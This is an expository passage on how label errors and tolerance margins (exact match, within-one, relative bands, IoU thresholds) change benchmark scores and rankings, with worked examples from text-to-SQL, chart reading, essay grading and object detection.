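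The last row of the table is biased toward GPT-5.5. The lexicographers reviewed only the 363 words on which at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the label, so a label could change only where GPT-5.5 had given a different answer. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 words. This bias does not explain the reversal, since GPT-5.5 was already ahead on the labels from 2022. Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, also gained 3.3 points from the last correction, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5.

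The largest change in rankings comes from benchmarks that ask a system to turn a question into a database query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of 498 examples from the BIRD benchmark and 62.8% of 121 examples from Spider 2.0-Snow. One BIRD question asked about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query used the "K-12" figure, which includes kindergarten.

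Jin and colleagues then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD examples, changing 48 of them, and ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions. A system called CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. The previous leader dropped to seventh and the runner-up to eleventh. The rank correlation between the two orderings was only 0.32, where 1 means the same order.

Some of these changes came from mistakes that a system shared with the annotators. In several reference queries, the annotators had forgotten to count each record only once. CHESS counted correctly and lost credit for it, while the system SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake as the annotators on two questions and gained credit. After the correction, SFT CodeS-15B's score fell from 56% to 52%. With only 100 examples, chance also explains part of the movement in the middle of the table. Jin and colleagues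 also reworded 19 of the questions, so some systems may have improved because the questions became clearer.

Agreement with wrong labels can also help identify a suspicious score. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 models on about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks and looked for questions that stronger models got "wrong" more often than weaker ones. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong label, according to an AI judge that combined the verdicts of several strong models. Many of the errors had been copied from older datasets.

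Reward models are trained to predict which answer people will prefer. One of those tested, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, while similar models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its makers tuned it too closely to them, but the model's answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

### When the order survives

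Many audits find a large number of wrong labels but almost no change in the ranking. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. The experts confirmed 668 as written, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided. Some revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, so the share of wrong answers is lower than these numbers suggest.

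On the corrected test, all seven models in the results table gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points, and none overtook another. The gaps between models remained, although Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, moving from third place to first. Zhai and colleagues used leading AI models to help check the answers, which may have biased some corrections towards answers that such models tend to give.

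In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 answers in the key, and a second AI reviewer had to confirm each objection. Together they rejected 125 answers. Dropping those questions raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and changed their ranking only by breaking one tie. The reviewers mainly checked questions that models had missed or disagreed on, so the 125 rejections do not give an error rate for the whole test. Clinicians have not yet reviewed the objections.

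Error rates of a few per cent are common in general knowledge tests too. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) checked a sample of questions by hand from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test. According to *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, this check led to an estimate that 6.49% of the questions contain errors, enough to change rankings in the worst-affected subjects. *Jais 3* also cites an estimate that wrong answers in the answer key limit scores on the Arabic version to about 96%.

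Errors at this level matter most once models score above 90%. Researchers then tend to treat the remaining mistakes as label noise and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked that assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* by cleaning samples from fifteen such benchmarks. One question mentioned 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, and the key gave 2. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from bad questions or wrong labels. But real failures remained, and on most tasks no model reached 100%. For example, one question described someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it" is full of ink, and most models answered incorrectly when asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee.

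Most of these audits miss the same kind of label error. Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions on which at least one model was marked wrong, and *Jais 3* acknowledges that its own audit cannot detect faults in questions on which every model is marked right. Such audits find the faulty labels that lower models' scores but miss those that raise them, so corrected scores nearly always rise. The missed errors are also the most likely to reverse a ranking.

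*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compares two ways of rescoring answers on ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs. Accepting corrected labels as well as the original ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Under a stricter rule, which accepted only the categories that reviewers found in the image, 13% of the answers previously counted as correct became wrong. Jin and colleagues avoided much of this problem by correcting a random sample, and four of their 16 systems lost points.

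### When exact match is the right rule

Exact match suits answers for which being close has no value. A patient number with one wrong digit belongs to another patient. A date in a legal contract is either right or wrong, because filing a day late misses the deadline. Categories with no order, such as bird species or blood types, have no nearby answers to accept. People can often check such labels against a record, and correcting them does more good than relaxing the scoring rule.

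Exact-match scoring misleads when it rejects a correct answer written in a different form, such as "2026-03-03" instead of "3 March 2026". *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) tested four models on questions about images and had an AI judge review the answers that automatic scoring had rejected. On ST-VQA, whose questions concern text in photographs, the judge accepted 28% to 48% of the rejected answers, which raised scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. On a set of machine-written questions about charts, it accepted at most 4%. Exact match worked well there, probably because most chart questions have one short answer.

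Clear instructions can prevent some of these rejections. In seven of the Spider 2.0-Snow questions that Jin and colleagues examined, the scoring program rejected otherwise correct queries because systems had not stripped quotation marks from their output, a requirement missing from the questions.

Even unordered categories can be divided too finely for exact match to be useful, as with the two meanings of "week". When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related meanings and rescored the same answers, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 95.6% to 98.7%. The scoring rule was still exact match, but it no longer penalised choices between meanings that lexicographers often disagree on.

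## How does a tolerance band change the score?

A tolerance band accepts any answer within a set margin of the label, so near misses count as correct while large errors still count as wrong. Almost every model scores higher under a band, and so does a guesser who ignores the items.

### Absolute, relative and time-window bands

An absolute band has the same margin for every item. On a scale of whole points, researchers often accept answers within one point of the label and call the result within-one accuracy. If the label is 4, answers of 3, 4 and 5 all count as correct.

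A relative band has a margin proportional to the label, such as 10%. It suits quantities that range from very small to very large, but the margin shrinks to zero as the label does. For a count of 7, a 10% margin is 0.7, so only 7 itself passes. Many scoring rules therefore combine a relative margin with a fixed one. *See, Measure, and Reason* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) scores AI models on how well they count cells in tissue images. A count passes if it is off by no more than one cell or 10% of the reference count, whichever is larger. Counts from 6 to 8 pass when the reference is 7, and counts from 52 to 62 pass when it is 57.

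A time-window band applies to events, such as seizures in a recording. A detection counts as correct if it falls within, say, two seconds of the moment an annotator marked. Scorers usually let each marked event match only one detection, because a detector could otherwise earn extra credit by raising several alarms in the same window.

### How far the score rises

Suppose an annotator's rating differs from an item's true value by a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ_h, and the model's rating differs from it by an independent error with standard deviation σ_m. If neither is biased, the difference between the two ratings has a variance of σ_h² + σ_m². The model's rating falls within a margin *m* of the label with probability

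$$\text{accuracy within } m = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_m^2}}\right)-1$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. On a scale of whole points, *m* = 0.5 represents exact match, because smaller differences round to zero, and *m* = 1.5 represents within-one accuracy. With σ_h = 0.7, the formula gives:

| Model's error σ_m | Exact match | Within one | Within two |
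|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect model) | 52.5% | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| 0.7 | 38.6% | 87.0% | 98.8% |
| 1.4 | 25.1% | 66.2% | 89.0% |

The row for σ_m = 0.7 also describes a second annotator as consistent as the first. Two such annotators agree exactly on 39% of items and within one point on 87%.

The figures are approximate. If the true values are whole numbers and both the annotator and the model round their ratings, the model with σ_m = 0.7 scores 37% and 85%. Scores are also somewhat higher at the ends of the scale, where a rating can be wrong in only one direction.

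The band is meant to stop a perfect model from losing credit for the annotators' small errors, and it raises the ceiling by 44 points. But the model with σ_m = 0.7 gains 48 points, because a one-point difference earns credit whether the annotator or the model caused it.

Averaging several people's ratings widens the gap between the two models, whereas a one-point tolerance band narrows it from 14 points to 10. If each label is the rounded average of three people's ratings, σ_h falls to 0.7/√3, or about 0.40. The perfect model's exact-match score then rises to 78%, but the score of the model with σ_m = 0.7 rises only to 46%, which leaves a gap of 32 points.

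Although the within-one rule narrows the gap between these two models, exact match needs about 1.6 times as many items to establish the better model's lead with the same confidence. Under exact match, the better model alone is right on about 27% of items and the weaker one alone on about 13%, mostly because of noise in the labels. Under the within-one rule, the figures are 11% and 1%, so on nearly every item that separates the models, the better model is the one that is right. A margin of two points is too wide, because both models then pass almost everything and the test needs roughly seven times as many items as under the within-one rule.

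### What a guesser scores

The chance baseline is the score that a guesser who ignores the items would get under the same scoring rule. On a five-point scale, a random guess matches the label 20% of the time. Under the within-one rule, a label of 1 or 5 accepts two of the five grades and a label of 2, 3 or 4 accepts three. If the grades are equally common, the guesser's expected score is

$$\frac{2+3+3+3+2}{25} = 52\%$$

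Real labels usually cluster, and a guesser can exploit that by always giving the most central grade. Suppose 5% of labels are 1, 20% are 2, 50% are 3, 20% are 4 and 5% are 5:

| Guesser | Distribution of labels | Exact match | Within one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grade | Equal | 20% | 52% |
| Always 3 | Equal | 20% | 60% |
| Random grade | Clustered | 20% | 58% |
| Always 3 | Clustered | 50% | 90% |

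On the clustered labels, a model with a within-one accuracy of 87% scores lower than a model that always answers 3. A within-one score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distribution of the labels.

The baseline also depends on the length of the scale. In *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), a language model reads fans' written survey comments and predicts each fan's 0-to-10 rating. Random guessing would match about 9% of the ratings exactly and come within one point of about 26%. For time windows, the baseline depends on how much of the recording the windows cover. If an hour of recording contains 60 events and the windows extend five seconds either side of each event, a detection placed at random has up to a 17% chance of being correct. With 15 seconds either side, the chance is up to 50%.

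*JevBench* (2026) uses no human labels. It tests whether the probabilities that each of 21 AI models assigns to a set of options are consistent with each other, and a test passes if the probabilities miss a consistency rule by no more than 0.05. A reference guesser that spreads its probability evenly over the options outscored all 21 models at every margin from 0.001 to 0.2. Its answers are consistent because they barely depend on the question.

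### Subtracting chance: the skill score

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain from a tolerance band was due to chance. Eight language models read 237 step-by-step solutions to physics problems, 107 of which contained an error, and had to name the first false step, if there was one. Neighbouring steps were often both defensible as the first error. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators chose the same step 43% of the time and were within one step of each other 64% of the time. Yeadon and colleagues therefore also scored the models with a margin of one step.

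For the chance baseline, they assumed that each model flagged the same solutions as before but picked the step at random. They ran the test with and without giving the models the correct final answer to each problem:

| | Models' gain from the margin | Guesser's gain | Skill, exact step | Skill, within one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the answer | 11.1 points | 13.6 points | 0.199 | 0.201 |
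| With the answer | 13.9 points | 18.5 points | 0.306 | 0.321 |

The guesser gained more than the models, and Yeadon and colleagues concluded that the higher scores were not evidence that the models were nearly right.

Comparing the two gains is not enough to support this conclusion. A model that finds the exact step 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so it could gain less than a guesser even if all its misses were one step away. The skill score takes the remaining room into account:

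$$\text{skill} = \frac{L - L_{\text{chance}}}{1 - L_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here *L* is the model's score and *L*_chance is the guesser's score with the same margin. Skill is 0 for the guesser and 1 for a model that is always right. Cohen's kappa has the same form.

To see what a constant skill score means, suppose a model knows the exact step on a share *s* of the items and picks at random on the rest. Its score is

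$$L = s + (1-s)\,L_{\text{chance}}$$

and solving for *s* gives the skill score, whatever the margin. Without the answer, the models in the study had a skill of 0.20 under both rules, which is what they would get by either finding the exact step or guessing. If their misses had clustered around the right step, their skill would have risen with the margin. That is what happens in the rating example. With five equally common grades, the perfect model's skill rises from about 0.4 to 0.9 and that of the model with σ_m = 0.7 from about 0.2 to 0.7. In that case the band forgives real near misses.

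A skill score depends on its chance baseline. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that the models flagged early steps more often than late ones, so a guesser that also favored early steps would be a stricter baseline. On the clustered grades above, a constant answer of 3 scores 90% under the within-one rule, and a random guesser scores 58%. The constant answer therefore has a skill of 0.76 relative to the random guesser, although it requires no knowledge of the items, so the best constant answer is a safer baseline.

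### Errors that stay inside the band

Tolerance bands can hide a constant bias, which is a common objection to them. With noise-free labels, a model that rates every item one point too high scores 100% under the within-one rule. With noisy labels, a bias can lower the score because the noise pushes some of the differences between model and label past the margin. At σ_h = 0.7, an otherwise perfect model that rates half a point too high scores 92% within one, compared with 97% for an unbiased model. But an unbiased model with random errors of about half a point also scores 92%, even though its errors largely cancel in a class's average grade, while the bias raises that average by half a point.

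Exact match does not show the direction of a bias either, so it helps to report another measure alongside the score. *The signal is the ceiling* reports exact match, within-one accuracy, the average size of the error and the mean signed error, which is negative if the model tends to rate too low. It also groups ratings of 5 to 8 as moderate and 9 or 10 as high, so a prediction of 9 for a fan who chose 8 is within one point but puts the fan in a different group.

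Wrong methods that happen to give nearly the right number are harder to detect. Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, found many such methods among AI agents that answer questions about card payments by writing database queries. The benchmark's makers keep the correct answers secret, so Ye reconstructed 401 of the 450 from earlier submissions that the official grader had accepted. Ye then scored the agents with the official scoring program, which rounds the more precise of two numbers to match the other before comparing them.

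Ye submitted one agent's answers for official grading. On the 332 hard questions, Ye's version had accepted 193 answers. Of these, 160 matched the reconstructed answer exactly, and the official grader accepted them all. The other 33 had passed only because of the tolerance, and the official grader rejected 19 of them (58%). For a second agent, 10 of 18 such answers were wrong.

The official grader uses the same rounding rule, so the tolerance was not the only cause. The reconstructed answers were apparently less precise than the official ones, which made it easier for wrong values to match. For one question, the correct average fee was 0.352294, but agents that ignored fee rules with a blank field, which apply to every transaction, got 0.353053. Both round to 0.35 at two decimals. The errors did not change Ye's main comparisons, since correcting for them moved the gaps between set-ups by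 less than three points and the gaps were 14 to 46 points.

Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, had language models write programs that simulate electricity grids. A program passed if its result matched the reference exactly, for whole numbers and yes-or-no answers, or came within 0.001 or 1% of it, for decimals. For one question, the correct lowest voltage in a 200-node grid is 0.9861, where 1 is the normal voltage. With a 1% tolerance, any answer from about 0.976 to 0.996 would pass, including 0.9820, which is the answer to a different question about a 1,354-node grid.

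Wu and colleagues re-ran a sample of accepted programs, and two engineers reviewed the suspicious ones. They estimated that 81.5% of the accepted programs performed the requested analysis. The others used the wrong grid, left out a requested change or read the wrong column of the results.

False acceptances also hid a difference between two ways of helping the models. On 170 tasks, both methods produced programs that returned an acceptable number, so the scoring rule rated the methods equal on those tasks. But 34.1% of the programs were false acceptances when the models received only error messages, compared with 12.4% when they also received selected documentation.

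A margin ten times tighter would have rejected about two in five of the false acceptances and fewer than 2% of the sound programs. If those rates held for the whole sample, the share of accepted programs that did the right analysis would rise from 81.5% to about 88%. Tightening rejects so few sound programs here because the reference is a simulator's output, and two correct programs give almost the same number. With human ratings and σ_h = 0.7, going from within-one to exact match lowers a perfect model's score by 44 points. About three in five false acceptances would still pass the tighter margin, so the band explains only part of the problem. A program that leaves out a change can also return exactly the right number if the change does not affect the result.

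### The edge of the band and the choice of margin

Critics also object to the hard edge of tolerance bands. With a margin of five years, an age estimate off by 4.9 years scores the same as a perfect one, while an estimate off by 5.1 years scores the same as one off by 40. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which describes a method for auditing software that handles job applications, sorts its statistics into pass, investigate and fail. It reports the raw value, a confidence interval and a p-value with every verdict, because results on either side of a boundary may barely differ.

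Computer rounding can cause the same problem. A difference of exactly 0.05 may be stored as 0.050000000000000044 and fail a margin of 0.05. Adding a tiny allowance to the comparison fixes this. On a scale of whole points, the edge of the band falls between possible answers, so rounding doesn't matter, but the score still jumps from full credit to none. Distance-weighted measures avoid this jump by giving less credit as the error grows.

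A more serious concern is that researchers can choose the margin after seeing the results. *Stochastic Order Learning* (2026), which trains models on noisy ratings, scores face-age estimates with the customary margin of five years. On RSNA, a medical dataset, a margin of 5 gave very poor scores, so the paper used 12, the smallest whole number at which its own method scored above 75% at every noise level. At one noise level, the method scored 69.5% with a margin of 10, 76.5% with 12 and 86.0% with 15. The 76.5% is therefore weak evidence of how good the method is, because the researchers chose the margin to get scores above 75%. The comparison with other methods is more reliable, because the paper also plots scores over a range of margins, and its method has the largest area under the curve at every noise level.

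Estimating the margin from separate data avoids an arbitrary choice. *The MADRS Pipeline* (2026) predicts patients' scores on the ten items of a depression scale and uses the predictions to check the work of clinical raters. For each item, it estimates from training data how large an error to expect in the prediction, and uses that as the margin. Only the part of a rater's disagreement beyond the margin counts against the rater, so a disagreement just beyond it has only a small effect.

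However, a margin based on observed errors grows with those errors. In this system, a less accurate predictor would lead to more rater mistakes being accepted. A margin based on the annotators' own inconsistency also grows as they become less consistent. If researchers set it at 1.96σ_h, a perfect model passes on 95% of items. With σ_h = 0.7, the margin is 1.37, and a model with σ_m = 0.7 scores 83%. If the annotators are twice as inconsistent, the margin doubles and the same model scores 92%.

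### Accuracy plotted against the margin

Researchers can avoid relying on a single margin by plotting accuracy for every margin from zero upwards, where accuracy is the share of predictions whose error is no larger than the margin. The area between this curve and the 100% line equals the model's average absolute error.

If two models have unbiased, normally distributed errors that are independent of the annotators' errors, the model with the smaller error scores higher at every margin, but the size of its lead varies. With σ_h = 0.7, the perfect model's lead over the model with σ_m = 0.7 grows from 14 points at a margin of 0.5 to about 17 points at 0.8, then falls to 10 points at 1.5 and 1 point at 2.5.

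Zhang and colleagues took responses with the right final answer and measured the share of cell counts that fell outside the tolerance band. Their own model, ASPECT, had the lowest share at all seven margins they tried. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 14.7 points with a margin of one cell to 25.6 points with a margin of 30%.

Curves cross when one model is exactly right more often but also makes more large errors. The two disease-severity models in the previous section are an example: Model A led on exact match, but Model B led by 98% to 70% within one step. *DeepTumorVQA* (2026) contains a real case. It tested three models on 2,169 questions about measurements in CT scans and accepted answers within four different margins:

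| Model | Within 5% | Within 10% | Within 20% | Within 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meissa agent | 79.0% | 84.7% | 92.7% | 98.8% |
| M3D-Phi3 | 73.4% | 84.0% | 96.2% | 99.7% |
| Meissa, without the agent | 69.7% | 83.9% | 96.7% | 100.0% |

The paper's table ranks the agent first at a 5% margin and last at 20%, although the text states that the ranking is the same at every margin. The agent is last at 20% because it missed by more than that on 7.3% of the questions, while the other two did so on less than 4%. If a 20% error in the size of a tumour could change a patient's treatment, the agent's higher score at 5% would be a poor reason to choose it. The models picked their answers from a list of options, so a wide margin may have accepted more than one option on some questions. At 50%, nearly every answer passes and the score no longer separates the models.

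Rankings are often stable across a middle range of margins and change at the extremes. In *JevBench*, no model moved more than four places between margins of 0.03 and 0.1, and the leader stayed the same. At 0.2, one model rose 15 places because two thirds of its violations were between 0.05 and 0.2. At 0.001, a model called CLM rose 14 places because it scores each option independently, so some of the consistency rules hold exactly for it by design.

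When models have similar scores, a small change in the margin can reorder them. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) had an AI judge mark twelve models' answers to questions about Indian financial regulation. The best and worst models were eight or nine points apart. Changing the allowed rounding between none, 0.1% and 1% moved some models by several places, though inconsistency in the judge may have caused some of that movement. Many benchmarks have not been tested this way. Tong and colleagues, for example, leave testing margins from 0.1% to 20% on their wireless problems to future work.

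## Which margins are used in practice, and how well have they held up?

Essay graders, chart benchmark designers, image annotators and audio researchers each use a customary margin because people's labels vary, but they chose the size in different ways.

### Essay scores within one point

Essay readers must give whole-number scores, although the quality of essays varies continuously. If an essay deserves 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 6, one careful reader may give it a 3 and another a 4. Testing programmes therefore commonly count scores one point apart as agreement and send an essay to a senior reader only when the gap is wider. One point is the smallest possible gap between two different whole-number scores, so programmes can adopt this rule without measuring how much readers differ.

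A one-point margin is more lenient on a shorter scale. It is a third of the range from 0 to 3 but a twenty-fourth of the range from 0 to 24. On a scale from 0 to 2, a grader who gives every essay a 1 is always within one point of every other grader.

According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a program scored nearly 9.7 million written answers on that season's reading and language arts tests. Human readers also scored about 28% of them, and their scores replaced the program's. On essays, each of two readers gives 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as spelling and grammar, and the student receives the sum of both readers' points. If the readers differ by more than one point, the student instead receives double an expert's score.

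To check the program, the state sent a random sample of about 9% of the essays to readers who did not see its scores. Averaged over the eight essay questions, the results were:

| | Scale of summed score | Exact match | One point off | Further off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions | 0–4 | 58% | 33% | 9% |
| Ideas | 0–6 | 54% | 36% | 10% |

The program was within one point of the human score about 90% of the time. The report gives no figure for how often two pairs of readers would come within one point of each other on these summed scales. For single readers it gives only exact matches. Two readers gave the same score 69% of the time for conventions and 64% for ideas. Each of the two models that the program combines matched a single reader about as often, at 67% and 72% for conventions and 66% and 69% for ideas. The program's 58% comes from a scale with five possible scores and the readers'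 69% from a scale with three, so comparing them directly would misleadingly make the program look far worse than people.

The Texas Education Agency requires its scoring program's exact agreement with the final human score on short answers to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two readers. It also sets limits on the difference in average scores and on quadratic weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure that penalises large misses more heavily. For summed essay scores, it uses only these two measures. It does not use within-one accuracy to decide whether the program passes.

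The exact-match rule flagged a problem on one tenth-grade question scored from 0 to 2. In a held-out sample, the program matched the final score on 77.0% of responses, while two readers matched each other on 84.1%. On the full random sample the gap shrank to 4.6 points and the question passed. A within-one rule would have counted only a 0 in place of a 2, or the reverse, as an error. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024), a leaflet for Texas schools from Education Service Center Region 13, still cites the looser measure to reassure the public, listing adjacent agreement among the evidence that the program works as expected.

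### The dispute over Shermis and Hamner's study

The best-known dispute over such figures concerns a 2012 study by Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner. They compared nine commercial scoring programs with human readers on eight sets of student writing from six US states, and concluded that the programs produced scores similar to people's. Newspapers reported that machines graded as well as humans.

Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, objects that Shermis and Hamner's study compared each human reader with the other reader, but compared each program with a "resolved" score made from both readers' scores. In four of the eight sets, the resolved score was the higher of the two.

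Suppose an essay deserves a 3.4, and each reader gives it a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4. Two readers agree 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time. The higher of their scores is 4 unless both give a 3, so a program that always answers 4 matches it 64% of the time. A third human reader who doesn't know that the higher score will count would match it only 47% of the time. The program appears to beat people by 12 points (64% against 52%) because it has learned the rule for combining scores.

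The published averages fit this account. In the four sets that used the higher score, readers' average scores were 0.12 to 0.18 points below the resolved average, while in the other sets the two averages were nearly identical. The typical program had higher exact agreement than the readers in only two sets, both of which used the higher score. In the other two sets that used it, the typical program did worse than the readers, so the rule does not explain everything.

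In one essay set, the resolved score was the first reader's score alone, so the second reader and the programs could be compared directly. The second reader matched the resolved score on 76% of essays for content and style and on 73% for grammar and spelling. The nine programs matched it on 55% to 70% and 55% to 69%, respectively.

The one-point margin could not help settle the dispute. Perelman left out the table of exact plus adjacent agreement because on many of the short scales it was 0.99 for both people and programs. The differences appeared only in exact agreement. The relative gap was largest on a set of essays scored from 0 to 24, where readers agreed exactly on 28% of essays and the typical program matched the resolved score on 12%.

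Shermis told Inside Higher Ed in 2013 that the criticisms mostly did not add up, and that the critics were doing little research of their own. He conceded that he had not run a regression analysis, and said that not running one was a condition of access to the vendors' software. His defence of using resolved scores was stronger. A testing programme reports the resolved score to the student, so a program meant to replace the readers should predict that score. *Artificial Intelligence Scoring Engines Parts I and II* (2018), from Ohio's Joint Education Oversight Committee, quotes a later article in which Shermis makes this narrower claim, that programs can replicate resolved scores. *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, from the Australian teachers' union AEU NT, notes that the testing researcher Randy Bennett shared Perelman's objection and that Shermis disputed its importance.

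Both sides can be right, because a program can predict resolved scores well without being more reliable than a reader. The 2012 data support the claim about prediction better than the claim about reliability. Texas now does what Perelman asked for and compares each of the program's models with one reader, and the readers with each other. For short answers, though, it still compares the program with a final score that an expert has sometimes settled. This probably matters little, because only about a quarter of short answers get a second reader and the two readers disagree on about 15% of those, so an expert decides roughly 4% of all short-answer scores.

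A wide margin can still expose a bad grader if the test is hard enough. In 2001, Powers and colleagues invited writing and computing specialists to write essays that would fool e-rater, a scoring program from the company that runs the GRE. According to a bibliography at Cal State LA, human readers scored within one point of each other on 92% of these essays, but e-rater scored within one point of the readers on only 65%, and its errors were usually scores that were too high.

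### The 5% rule for reading charts

Someone reading a value off a bar chart without printed numbers has to judge where the top of the bar falls between two gridlines. To allow for this, benchmarks such as PlotQA (2020) and ChartQA (2022) count a numerical answer as correct if it is within 5% of the reference answer. Later benchmarks copied the 5% margin so that their results would be comparable. *ChartAgent* (Kaur, Srishankar and colleagues, 2025) lists ten benchmarks that use it and describes it as a convention that balances strictness against the difficulty of reading charts.

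The 5% convention failed on calendar years, which nobody has to estimate. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) point out in *EvoChart* that if the answer is the year 2008, the rule accepts 1995. Because 5% of 2008 is about 100, it accepts every year from 1908 to 2108. A relative margin makes sense only for numbers that measure an amount from zero, which calendar years do not.

Years show the problem most clearly, but it affects other values too, because reading errors depend on the range of the axis while the 5% margin depends on the value. On an axis from 95 to 100, a bar at 98 has a margin of 4.9 in each direction, so any point on the axis passes. On an axis from 0 to 100, a bar at 2 has a margin of 0.1, which is a thousandth of the axis and too small for most people to see. A margin set as a share of the axis range would match the difficulty of reading the chart more closely.

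Huang and colleagues changed the rule so that the 5% margin applies only when the reader has to estimate the value. If the chart prints the value, as with years and labelled bars, the answer must match exactly. *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a successor to ChartQA, requires years to match exactly but keeps the 5% margin for every other number, even one printed on the chart. An answer of 50 for a bar labelled 52 therefore passes in ChartQAPro but fails in EvoChart's benchmark.

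Models score far lower on the new benchmarks. GPT-4o scores 85.7% on ChartQA and 49.8% on the benchmark from Huang and colleagues. It is unclear how much of that gap is due to the new scoring rule, because the charts and questions are also different, and neither paper rescored the same answers under both rules.

None of this work measured how far apart people's readings are. Masry and colleagues came closest. Their reviewers accepted differences of less than 1% when they checked each other's estimated values, a margin five times tighter than the one for models. The reviewers initially agreed on 66% of all answers, but that figure includes questions that do not ask for an estimate.

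*Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (Soarez, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) requires exact years on ChartQAPro but still applies the older, plain 5% rule to numbers on ChartQA, which accepts 1995 when the correct answer is 2008.

### Do chart rankings survive other margins?

Kaur and colleagues tested their system, ChartAgent, and ten other models with six margins. ChartAgent uses software tools to measure bars and slices in the image instead of estimating them at a glance. These are some of the scores on ChartBench, a benchmark in which about three quarters of the charts have no printed values:

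| Model | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartAgent | 40.2 | 59.8 | 67.8 | 71.4 | 76.6 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o | 39.2 | 42.1 | 46.5 | 54.5 | 57.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 35.4 | 37.8 | 44.8 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 34.0 | 37.3 | 41.5 | 49.4 | 54.6 | 59.3 |
| DePlot | 26.0 | 31.2 | 34.9 | 41.4 | 40.3 | 43.2 |

ChartAgent scores highest at every margin, and Kaur and colleagues conclude that its advantage does not depend on the 5% rule. But DePlot's score falls when the margin widens from 5% to 10%. Every answer within 5% is also within 10%, so the score cannot fall if the same answers are scored both times.

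The other ten models were apparently scored on fewer questions than ChartAgent at every margin except 5%, so the comparison is fair only at 5%, where ChartAgent leads by 16 points. All of ChartAgent's scores, and the other models' scores at 5%, correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 3,800, the number of questions in the test. At the other five margins, every score of the other ten models corresponds to a whole number out of 2,100.

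The ten other models can still be compared with one another at the remaining margins. GPT-4o leads at all five, but the order below it changes with the margin. Qwen2-VL falls from a tie for second place at 0.1% to fifth at 15%, while DeepSeek-VL2 rises from fifth to second. Their scores are within about three points of each other at both margins, so some of this movement could be chance.

ChartAgent's accuracy rises by almost 20 points when the margin widens from 0.1% to 1%, while no other model gains more than about six. This is expected of a system that measures bars, since its answers are close but rarely exact. A margin of 0.1% would hide its ability to get close. Kaur and colleagues add that a financial forecast may need a tighter margin than an everyday question.

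How a program cleans up answers before comparing them can matter more than the margin. Kaur and colleagues had GPT-4o remove units and symbols first, and in one of their examples it turns an answer of "5K" into 5 to match a reference answer of 5. That is right if the axis is labelled in thousands. Otherwise it removes a thousandfold error before the 5% margin is applied.

### Boxes around objects

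The customary margin for boxes comes from PASCAL VOC, an annual object-detection competition that ran from 2005 to 2012. A detected box counted as correct if its overlap with the reference box was more than 50%. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues (2010) explained in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* that they had deliberately set the threshold low because the reference boxes were inaccurate. For example, where to draw the box around a person with arms and legs spread is partly a matter of opinion.

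A 50% overlap threshold is very lenient for large objects. A box of the right size can be off to one side by a third of its width and still pass, and so can a centred box that is 41% too wide and too tall. Few annotators differ by that much on a clearly visible car. The same threshold is strict for tiny objects. A box that is two pixels too far right and two pixels too low has an overlap of 92% on an object 100 pixels wide and tall, but 47% on an object 10 pixels wide and tall, which fails.

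Researchers changed the rule in both directions. The ImageNet detection challenge relaxed it for small objects. For a reference box *w* pixels wide and *h* pixels high, the required overlap became

$$\min\left(0.5,\ \frac{wh}{(w+10)(h+10)}\right)$$

which allows a box to extend about five pixels past the object on every side. For the 10-pixel object the threshold is 0.25, and for square objects wider than about 24 pixels it remains 0.5. COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that replaced PASCAL VOC as the standard test, tightened the rule for everything else by averaging scores over the ten overlap thresholds described earlier, in order to reward detectors that place boxes precisely. Two annotators can fail the strictest of them, as with the boxes 96 and 104 pixels wide.

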